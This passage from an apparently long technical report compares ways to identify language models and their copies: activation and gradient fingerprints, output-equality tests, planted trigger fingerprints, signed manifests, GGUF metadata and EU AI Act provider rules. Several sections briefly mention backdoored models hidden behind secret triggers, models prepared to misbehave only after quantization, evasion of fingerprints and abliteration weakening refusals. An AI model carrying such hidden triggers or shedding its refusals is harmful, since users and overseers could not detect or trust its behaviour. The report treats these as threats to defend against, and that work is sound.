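Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, also found that the method barely separated related models from unrelated ones. They blamed the safetensors format, but that is unlikely to be the cause, because the same weights give the same activations in any storage format.

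The score works better for ranking candidates. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a test with 34 models in which the correct source ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21. A moderator could use this ranking to choose which models to examine more closely.

### Functional networks

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from brain imaging. It runs each model on ten passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and records one layer's activations at every token. It then uses independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of units that tend to be active together, which are the model's functional networks.

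Each network's average activity rises and falls over a passage. The method compares this pattern for every network in one model with the pattern for every network in the other, using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. If one network's activity over three tokens is 1, 5 and 2 and another's is 10, 90 and 30, the correlation is 1. The method averages each of the 4,096 correlations over the passages and takes the highest average as the final score.

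Liu and colleagues treat scores above 0.5 as evidence of a common origin. Llama 2 7B scored 0.95 with its chat version, while the chat version scored 0.21 and 0.30 with two models that have the same architecture but were trained separately. SOLAR 10.7B scored 0.57 with Mistral 7B. SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral's weights by extending the model from 32 layers to 48.

The threshold leaves little room for error. A copy of the Llama 2 chat model with half its weights pruned scored 0.501, lower than the score of 0.537 between the 7-billion-weight and 3-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues regard this as a correct family match, though it doesn't necessarily mean that either Qwen model is a copy of the other.

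### Changes from layer to layer

Tang and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on how the residual stream changes as it passes through the model. They use 200 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset for studying toxic language. For each text's last token, the method calculates three numbers per layer:

- the size of the layer's change, divided by the size of the residual stream before it
- the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's
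- the distance from the starting point.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, which start at (3, 4), become (6, 8) after the first layer and become (6, 4) after the second. The first layer's input has size 5 and its change has size 5, so the ratio is 1, and the distance from the start is 5. The second layer's input has size 10 and its change has size 4, so the ratio is 0.4. The difference from the first ratio is −0.6, and the distance from the start is 3.

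Reordering or rotating the residual stream doesn't change any of these sizes, so this trajectory fingerprint should still work after the rotations that break residual signatures.

The method subtracts each layer's average over the texts, puts the three kinds of number on a common scale and compares two models by cosine similarity. If one model has more layers than the other, the method matches layers by relative depth. In the main test, all 98 related pairs scored at least 0.5 and all 672 unrelated pairs scored below 0.5. However, the unrelated pairs came from only 21 combinations of families, so they provide much less evidence than 672 independent comparisons would.

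The table shows how the three methods scored after common changes. The merging column compares EvoLLM-JP 7B with each of the three models whose weights it combines.

| Method and test | Fine-tuning | Pruning | GPTQ | Merging | Reordering | Unrelated models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA, as tested in *REEF* | Above 0.99 | 0.93 to 1.00 | No separate score | 0.94 to 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.24 on average |
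| CKA, as tested by Tang and colleagues | Above 0.99 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 on average |
| Functional networks | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.97 | Not tested | 0.84 to 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Trajectory | Above 0.99 | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.88 on average | 0.81 on average | 1.00 | 0.25 on average |

The two tests of CKA sometimes give different scores for the same public model. A chat version of Llama 2 7B that its developers had pruned to 1.3 billion weights scored 0.97 in one and 0.42 in the other. A platform would therefore have to check any published threshold with its own software.

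It would also have to keep its test texts secret. Tang and colleagues trained two models to lower their similarity to the originals on a known set of texts. Similarity scores on those texts fell towards −1, but scores on a separate, private set stayed above 0.5. Publishing everything needed to check a trajectory fingerprint would therefore make it less reliable, whereas anyone can check a published file hash.

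### Gradients

Wu and colleagues' method is usually described as behavioural, but it tests weight matrices one at a time. It multiplies a matrix by random noise x to get an output o, then calculates how much the length of o would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient:

G = xᵀo / ‖o‖

The fingerprint consists of 16 numbers: 14 statistics of the gradients, such as their average, spread and size, plus the number of weights and layers in the model. Using the distances between fingerprints, the method assigned 47 of 50 fine-tuned models to the right group among eight base models. It needed at least an hour and 20 to 30 GB of GPU memory per model.

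The fingerprint probably contains little information about the weights. The size of G equals the size of the noise, whatever the weights are, because o/‖o‖ always has length 1. The spread depends almost entirely on the noise and the shape of the matrix. All eight base models had different tensor shapes, so a program could have told them apart by reading their file headers.

This may also be why Wu and colleagues found that a Gemma model and a Llama model from different companies had very similar fingerprints. They left GGUF and other quantized files to future work.

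### The same weights can write different text

Collecting a model's outputs is easier than recording its activations, because it only requires sending the model text. The simplest test is to give two models the same prompts, have each always choose its most probable next token, and check whether the replies match exactly. But the replies can differ even when the weights are identical.

This happens because rounding depends on the order of addition, as described earlier. GPU software often splits long sums differently depending on how many requests it processes together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens when run alone than when run in a batch.

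On a shared server, the batch depends on other users' requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the server's calculation can be repeatable for a given batch yet look random to each user. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different replies.

In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run of a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so the two replies used different words at that point.

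Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across the combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The standard deviation of its reply length, averaged over the problems, was about 9,000 tokens. Both standard deviations fell to zero when the calculations used FP32 instead of BF16.

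Software can also fix the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes replacing the operations that depend on batch size with versions that don't. This makes replies repeatable on one kind of hardware, but people run open models on many kinds. Exact matching would also miss quantized copies, since Kaya found that even 8-bit copies usually produced different text from their originals.

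### Comparing many replies

A statistical test can allow for this variation by comparing many replies from each source. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If the sources behave alike, replies from different sources should agree about as often as replies from the same source.

Suppose source P answers a prompt with "a red car" and "a red bus", while source Q answers with "a blue car" and "the blue bus". P's replies agree in two positions and Q's in one. The four pairs with one reply from each source agree in 2, 0, 1 and 1 positions, or 1 on average. The test statistic adds the two within-source averages and subtracts twice the between-source average:

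2 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 1

A program can test whether this could be due to chance by shuffling the replies between the sources many times and recalculating the statistic each time. Four replies are far too few for a firm answer. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 replies per prompt from each source, of up to 50 tokens each.

With that many replies, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials, while wrongly rejecting an unchanged model at most 5% of the time. The alterations were 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, conversion to FP16 and a statistical watermark in the output text. The test detected FP16 conversion, which changes the model very little, much less often.

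The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave replies that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B service gave replies about as different from the published model's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Its replies were also less varied, so the service may have used different sampling settings instead of different weights.

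This test can't establish where a model came from. A quantized copy will probably often fail it, even though the copy was made from the original model. A different model could pass if its replies were similar enough.

### Checking each token

Karvonen and colleagues use a more sensitive test that lets customers check whether a company is running the promised model. Chat services usually add random numbers to the scores of possible tokens and choose the token with the highest total. If the customer knows the random seed, a trusted copy of the model can repeat the choice. The customer feeds the company's reply to the copy and compares each token with the one the copy would have chosen.

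If the company's token has a total of 4.99 and the copy's top-scoring token has 5.00, rounding could explain the difference, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious. The customer averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on different hardware.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens. A related method that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens, but it can't show that the model generated the text.

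Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could show, without relying on a statistical threshold, that a company had run particular weights. But one system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 44 minutes per token for Llama 2 7B.

Activations can therefore be used either to match a 4-bit copy to its original or to distinguish the two. GPTQ copies score an average of 0.88 on the trajectory fingerprint and count as matches, while Karvonen and colleagues treat 4-bit rounding as a fault to detect.

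### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret trigger. If a suspect model gives the same reply to that trigger, it probably came from the developer's model. If each customer's copy has a different trigger and reply, the developer could also tell whose copy leaked. Comparing the models' ordinary behaviour can't show this if the copies started out identical.

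Training a separate copy of the model for every customer takes a lot of compute. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train a second neural network to turn a written description of the trigger and reply into a small update to the model's weights. Once trained, the second network can produce an update for a new customer in a single step.

The researchers tested 300 descriptions on each of 15 models. A planted reply passed their statistical test if the model's reply had become significantly more like the planned one, even if it didn't match exactly. The planted replies passed 96% to 100% of the time at full precision and 94% to 100% of the time after 8-bit quantization, and they mostly survived further training. The researchers didn't test 4-bit copies.

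This approach can identify a model only if the developer planted a reply before release, and someone who makes a harmful model has little reason to do that. Planting each reply also changes the weights, so every customer's file has its own hash.

### Behaviour as a definition of identity

People who run a model care mostly about what it does, so there is a good case for defining its identity by its behaviour. A behavioural test can identify a model after conversion from a PyTorch checkpoint to safetensors and then to GGUF, and function-preserving rewrites affect the test only through small rounding differences. Some of these tests also work after quantization.

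A platform that identifies models this way has to run every upload. At an hour per model, processing the 3.27 million public repositories in Düzgün's scan would take about 370 years on one GPU. The trajectory fingerprint should be much faster, because running 200 short texts through a model with 7 billion weights takes only seconds of computation on a fast GPU, though loading the model may take longer. A model with a trillion weights needs several GPUs just to hold it. Hashing a model's tensors takes seconds and doesn't require running the model.

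The result also depends on the inputs. Chen and colleagues aim for a model that behaves exactly like the original except when it receives the trigger. If they succeeded perfectly, no test without the trigger would find a difference. A test would also miss a harmful reply that someone had hidden behind a secret phrase, unless it included that phrase.

Ordinary training is less selective. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. A test on a few general prompts is therefore likely to detect many accidental or broad changes, but it can't rule out a deliberate, narrow one. A test that bypasses the chat template would also miss an attack in the template, such as the Mir2k malware.

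Output tests can also match a model whose weights were not copied. If someone trained a new model from random weights until it gave every reply the same probability as another model did, no test of their outputs could tell the two apart. A moderator worried about dangerous abilities might want to match the imitation, but the match would be wrong in a dispute over copied weights.

The evidence that activations can identify imitations is weak. FuseLLM 7B started from Llama 2 7B and learned partly from the output probabilities of OpenLLaMA and MPT. *REEF* reports scores of 0.67 and 0.62 with those two models and counts them as successful matches. But Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.73 for unrelated pairs of models, so scores in the 0.60s may not be evidence of imitation.

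Like weight similarity scores, activation fingerprints have trouble distinguishing a listed model from its harmless relatives. The fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B all had trajectory scores above 0.999, while GPTQ copies of other models averaged 0.88. To tell a harmful model from its harmless relatives, a platform would need to test for the harmful behaviour.

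## Recorded origin: model cards, signatures and legal tests

Hashes, similarity scores and behavioural tests identify a model by examining it. People can also identify a model by its history: who published it, which model it came from and how someone changed it. Weights don't contain a readable account of this history, so someone has to record it at the time, and others have to decide whether to believe the record.

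### Base models declared on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, the usual place to record a model's origin is the model card, a page that describes the model and can include a tag naming its base model. Uploaders can omit this information. Lan and colleagues, who developed TensorSketch, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026. Only 25.8%, about 710,000, had usable base-model information.

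Popular models were somewhat better documented, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still had no such information, compared with more than 88% of rarely downloaded models. Few of these models can have lacked a tag because they had no parent, since fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on the site by 2025, by the researchers' count.

Some existing tags are wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer matches the true lineage. For example, someone who duplicates a repository and trains the model further may leave the old card in place. A tag also names a repository rather than a particular set of weights, so it becomes ambiguous if the parent's publisher later replaces the files.

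Even an unreliable tag can save a lot of work, because a platform can check it by measuring the similarity between the model's weights and those of its declared parent, which takes one comparison instead of millions. If the test wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs, a tag that names an unrelated model has only that chance of passing. Roughly two million repositories don't declare a parent, so they can't be checked this way.

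### Origin fields in GGUF files

A GGUF file can carry its own account of where it came from. The specification from ggml defines these fields, among others:

| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| `general.quantized_by` | The name of the person who quantized the model |
| `general.source.repo_url` | The repository of the model that someone converted |
| `general.source.uuid` | An identifier for that model |
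| `general.base_model.count` | The number of parent models |
| `general.base_model.{id}.name` | The name of each parent |

EvoLLM-JP 7B combines the weights of three models, and a GGUF copy of it could list all three as parents in its metadata. Another metadata field can describe how the converter rearranged the tensors, which would help someone trying to undo the conversion.

All of these fields are optional, and none holds a signature or is meant for a hash of the source file. Anyone can change the name in `general.quantized_by` without changing the weights. KerfuffleV2's gguf-frankenstein can give a file another model's metadata. Such edits change the file hash, but someone who never saw the earlier version can't use the hash to detect them.

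The source identifier could be more useful than the names. The gguf-hash program can compute a UUID from a file's tensor data, so a converter could store the source file's UUID in `general.source.uuid`. Readers would then know exactly which weights the uploader meant, but they still couldn't tell whether the file was made from them, because anyone can copy a UUID into an unrelated file.

### Signed manifests

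A digital signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The signer computes the signature from the statement and a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the statement has changed.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing models. The signed statement is a manifest, a list of the model's files with a hash of each. BioMistral-7B's folder has nine files, so its manifest would have nine entries. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files.

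Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a program that produces these signatures, works like this by default:

1. The program hashes every file and lists each file's path and digest.
2. The publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account and receives a short-lived certificate for that identity.
3. The program signs the list and records the event in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
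4. A user's copy of the program later checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

The log also lets publishers watch for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends this format. It also describes computing a single root hash from all the digests in the manifest, which would give a model like BioMistral-7B one identifier for all nine files.

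These are still hashes of files, so they break as easily as any other file hash. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files before they check the signature. Resharding the model or correcting the author's name would make the check fail. The Sigstore program's design allows for manifests of tensor hashes, which would still match after such changes, but version 1.1.1 supports only hashes of whole files and pieces of files.

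A successful signature check proves that someone with a particular identity vouched for these exact files, but not that the files are safe. If the Mir2k attacker had signed the malicious GGUF files, the signatures would have been valid and would have shown only which account signed them.

A signature also doesn't prove who trained the model. Someone could sign another developer's files under their own name, and both their signature and the developer's would pass verification. The public log would record which signature came first, but this helps only if the real developer signed promptly. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, though its reason is that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication.

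### Signed conversion records

A signature on the original model doesn't cover a quantized copy, because the copy has different files. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants whoever makes a derived model, including a quantized one, to sign it separately. The new signature can include a claim about which inputs and process they used. In 2025 the signing software did not yet support such claims, though its developers planned to add support.

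Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, gives a detailed example of such a record. It is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not an adopted standard, and the draft expired in October. The record for a quantized model contains:

- the hash of the original weights and the signature on them
- the hash of the quantized file
- the method, such as Q4_K_M
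- the version of the quantization program and a hash of the program itself
- each layer's hash before and after quantization, with the size of the rounding errors
- the time, the signer and the signature.

Suppose a user has a Q4_K_M file and its record. A program checks the record's signature, hashes the file and confirms that the hash matches the output hash in the record. It then looks for a record signed by the original developer that contains the first record's input hash. If it finds one, the two records connect the file to the developer, and the program doesn't need to compare weights. A longer chain works the same way, with the output hash of each step serving as the input hash of the next.

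Each link is only as trustworthy as its signer. A dishonest uploader could quantize one model and enter another model's hash as the source. Someone with both the quantized file and the claimed source can catch this by recomputing the errors between their weights. For the Q4_0 version of the earlier four-weight block, the largest error is 0.0075 and the mean squared error is about 0.000022. With an unrelated source, the errors would typically be about as large as the weights. This check works even for a GPTQ file that nobody can reproduce exactly.

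Sharif also suggests rejecting files with unusually large errors, which could indicate tampering. This check would miss a model that someone had prepared to misbehave only after quantization. Ordinary rounding alone triggers the bad behaviour in such a model, so the errors would look normal and the record would be accurate.

The proposed record has no field for the importance matrix or calibration data, so another person often couldn't repeat the conversion from the record alone. The hash of the original weights covers the tensors in a "canonical order", but Sharif doesn't define that order, so two programs could compute different hashes for the same model.

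A platform that performs conversions is well placed to sign these records. Hugging Face has a page that quantizes models for users, so the site could record both hashes without relying on the user's word. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise suggests that a platform could adapt a model to a new format and make signed claims about it.

### Computing the hashes in advance

Some conversions give the same tensor bytes every time, so a registry could convert a known model in all the common ways and store the hashes of the results. If one of those results later appeared under another name, a lookup would identify both the source and the conversion without the uploader's cooperation.

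File hashes would work poorly for this because they depend on unpredictable metadata, such as the name of the uploader's source folder. The registry would need to store tensor hashes instead.

Tensor hashes also keep the registry small. Without an importance matrix, llama.cpp quantizes each tensor using only that tensor's own weights, so the registry needs a hash of each tensor in each number type but not of every mixture of types. A model with a thousand tensors and two possible types for each would need only 2,000 hashes.

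Llama 3.1 8B has about 290 tensors. With 20 number types, that makes about 5,800 hashes, or 186 KB at 32 bytes each. Even if the rounding rules had changed ten times, the registry would need less than 2 MB for this model.

| Derived model | Could a registry list it in advance? |
| --- | --- |
| Re-saved or resharded | Yes, if the tensor bytes stay the same |
| GGUF in FP32, FP16 or BF16 | Yes, for each version of the conversion rules |
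| Plain Q8_0 or Q4_0 | Yes, for each version of the rounding rule |
| k-quants without an importance matrix | Nearly always |
| k-quants with an importance matrix | Only if the registry has the same matrix file |
| GPTQ or AWQ | Rarely |
| Further-trained or merged | Only if the registry already has that model |

In the earlier rough count of GGUF files for one popular model, half came from regular publishers with their own importance matrices and half from occasional publishers. If all the occasional publishers used the default settings, the registry would match at least half of the files. It would probably match a smaller share of downloads, because regular publishers tend to have more users. Regular publishers could close much of this gap by releasing their importance matrices.

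A registry that covered only well-known base models would miss most of Hugging Face, since nearly all the models there are fine-tuned. Precomputed hashes suit blocklists better, because a platform that removes a model already has the files and can hash the model's plain conversions before anyone uploads them. A match on a large matrix would almost never be accidental, so the platform would avoid the hundreds of wrong matches that a similarity score could produce. It would have to ignore small tensors such as normalisation weights, which unrelated models can share.

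### When EU rules treat a modifier as a new provider

Regulators face a similar question about identity when someone modifies a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a test.

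The Commission counts everything the original provider does after the start of the main training run as part of one model's lifecycle, so a company's own 4-bit copy is legally the same model as the original. The Commission mentions quantization, distillation and merging as techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. A distilled copy might also count as the same model, even if it started from random weights and no weight similarity score linked it to the original.

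Anyone else becomes a provider only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. As a rough guide, the Commission considers whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

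A plain quantized copy falls far below this threshold. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens of training text. The guidelines estimate its training compute by multiplying these numbers together and then by 6:

6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 operations

A third of that is about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Even if quantization took a thousand operations per weight, it would use only 1.7 × 10^12, and the threshold is about 70 billion times higher. Running a million tokens of calibration text through the model for GPTQ would take about 3.4 × 10^15 operations, still about 36 million times below the threshold. Arguably none of this compute counts anyway, because for models without systemic risk the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and plain rounding involves no training.

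Someone who uploads a quantized copy of another company's model therefore doesn't become its provider. The European Commission says on its *General FAQ* page about the guidelines that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

However, compute is a poor guide to how much quantization changes a model's behaviour. Quantization can weaken a model's refusals or partly undo unlearning, and abliteration also changes behaviour with little compute. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative and require a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could still find that a modification that used little compute had made a significant change.

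Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre have considered measuring behaviour directly, by comparing two models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. They found it hard to decide how different a model must be to count as new, partly because switching software can change as many answers as 8-bit quantization does. With a very low threshold, a model would count as new after only a software change.

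The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It can also revise them, though Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of changes up to late July, mentions no new test for modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the answers to common questions published by the Commission's AI Office relate a modifier's duties to the extent of the change and to who controls the resulting system.

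The compute test determines who has a provider's duties, but not whether two files are the same model for other purposes. Other parts of the Act depend on how a system is used. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose changes turn an AI system into a high-risk one can become its new provider. A company that adapted a chatbot to rank job applicants could become the new provider this way, even if it didn't change any weights.

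The EU's new ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material also wouldn't require a regulator to trace a copied model to its original. Mayer Brown reports that the ban covers systems offered for that purpose and systems offered without reasonable safeguards, and that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A system using a re-saved or quantized copy of a banned system's model would be banned for the same reasons as the original system.

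### Who has a reason to keep honest records

Well-known developers benefit from accurate records because others may use their names. NVIDIA signs each version of its models, and according to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model published in NVIDIA's own catalogue since March 2025 carries a signature. Users who know that a company signs all its models can treat an unsigned model bearing its name as suspect.

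People who publish quantized copies have a similar but weaker incentive. Users want to know that a copy came from the model in its title, so a publisher with a record of accurate labels will probably attract more downloads. A false claim signed under a known identity also damages the publisher's reputation.

People who upload models that platforms want to remove have little reason to keep an honest record of their origin. They may name a famous parent model to attract users, as the uploaders of abliterated GLM-5.3 models did, and the name may be accurate. But if platforms began using those names to find and remove models, uploaders could leave them out. New accounts are easy to create, so an uploader who signs with one risks little.

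Signed records therefore work well for users deciding which models to accept. A hospital, for example, can run only models signed by developers it trusts. A public platform can't easily be that strict. If Hugging Face had required a base-model tag in March 2026, nearly three-quarters of its repositories would not have met the requirement, and most of those were probably harmless.
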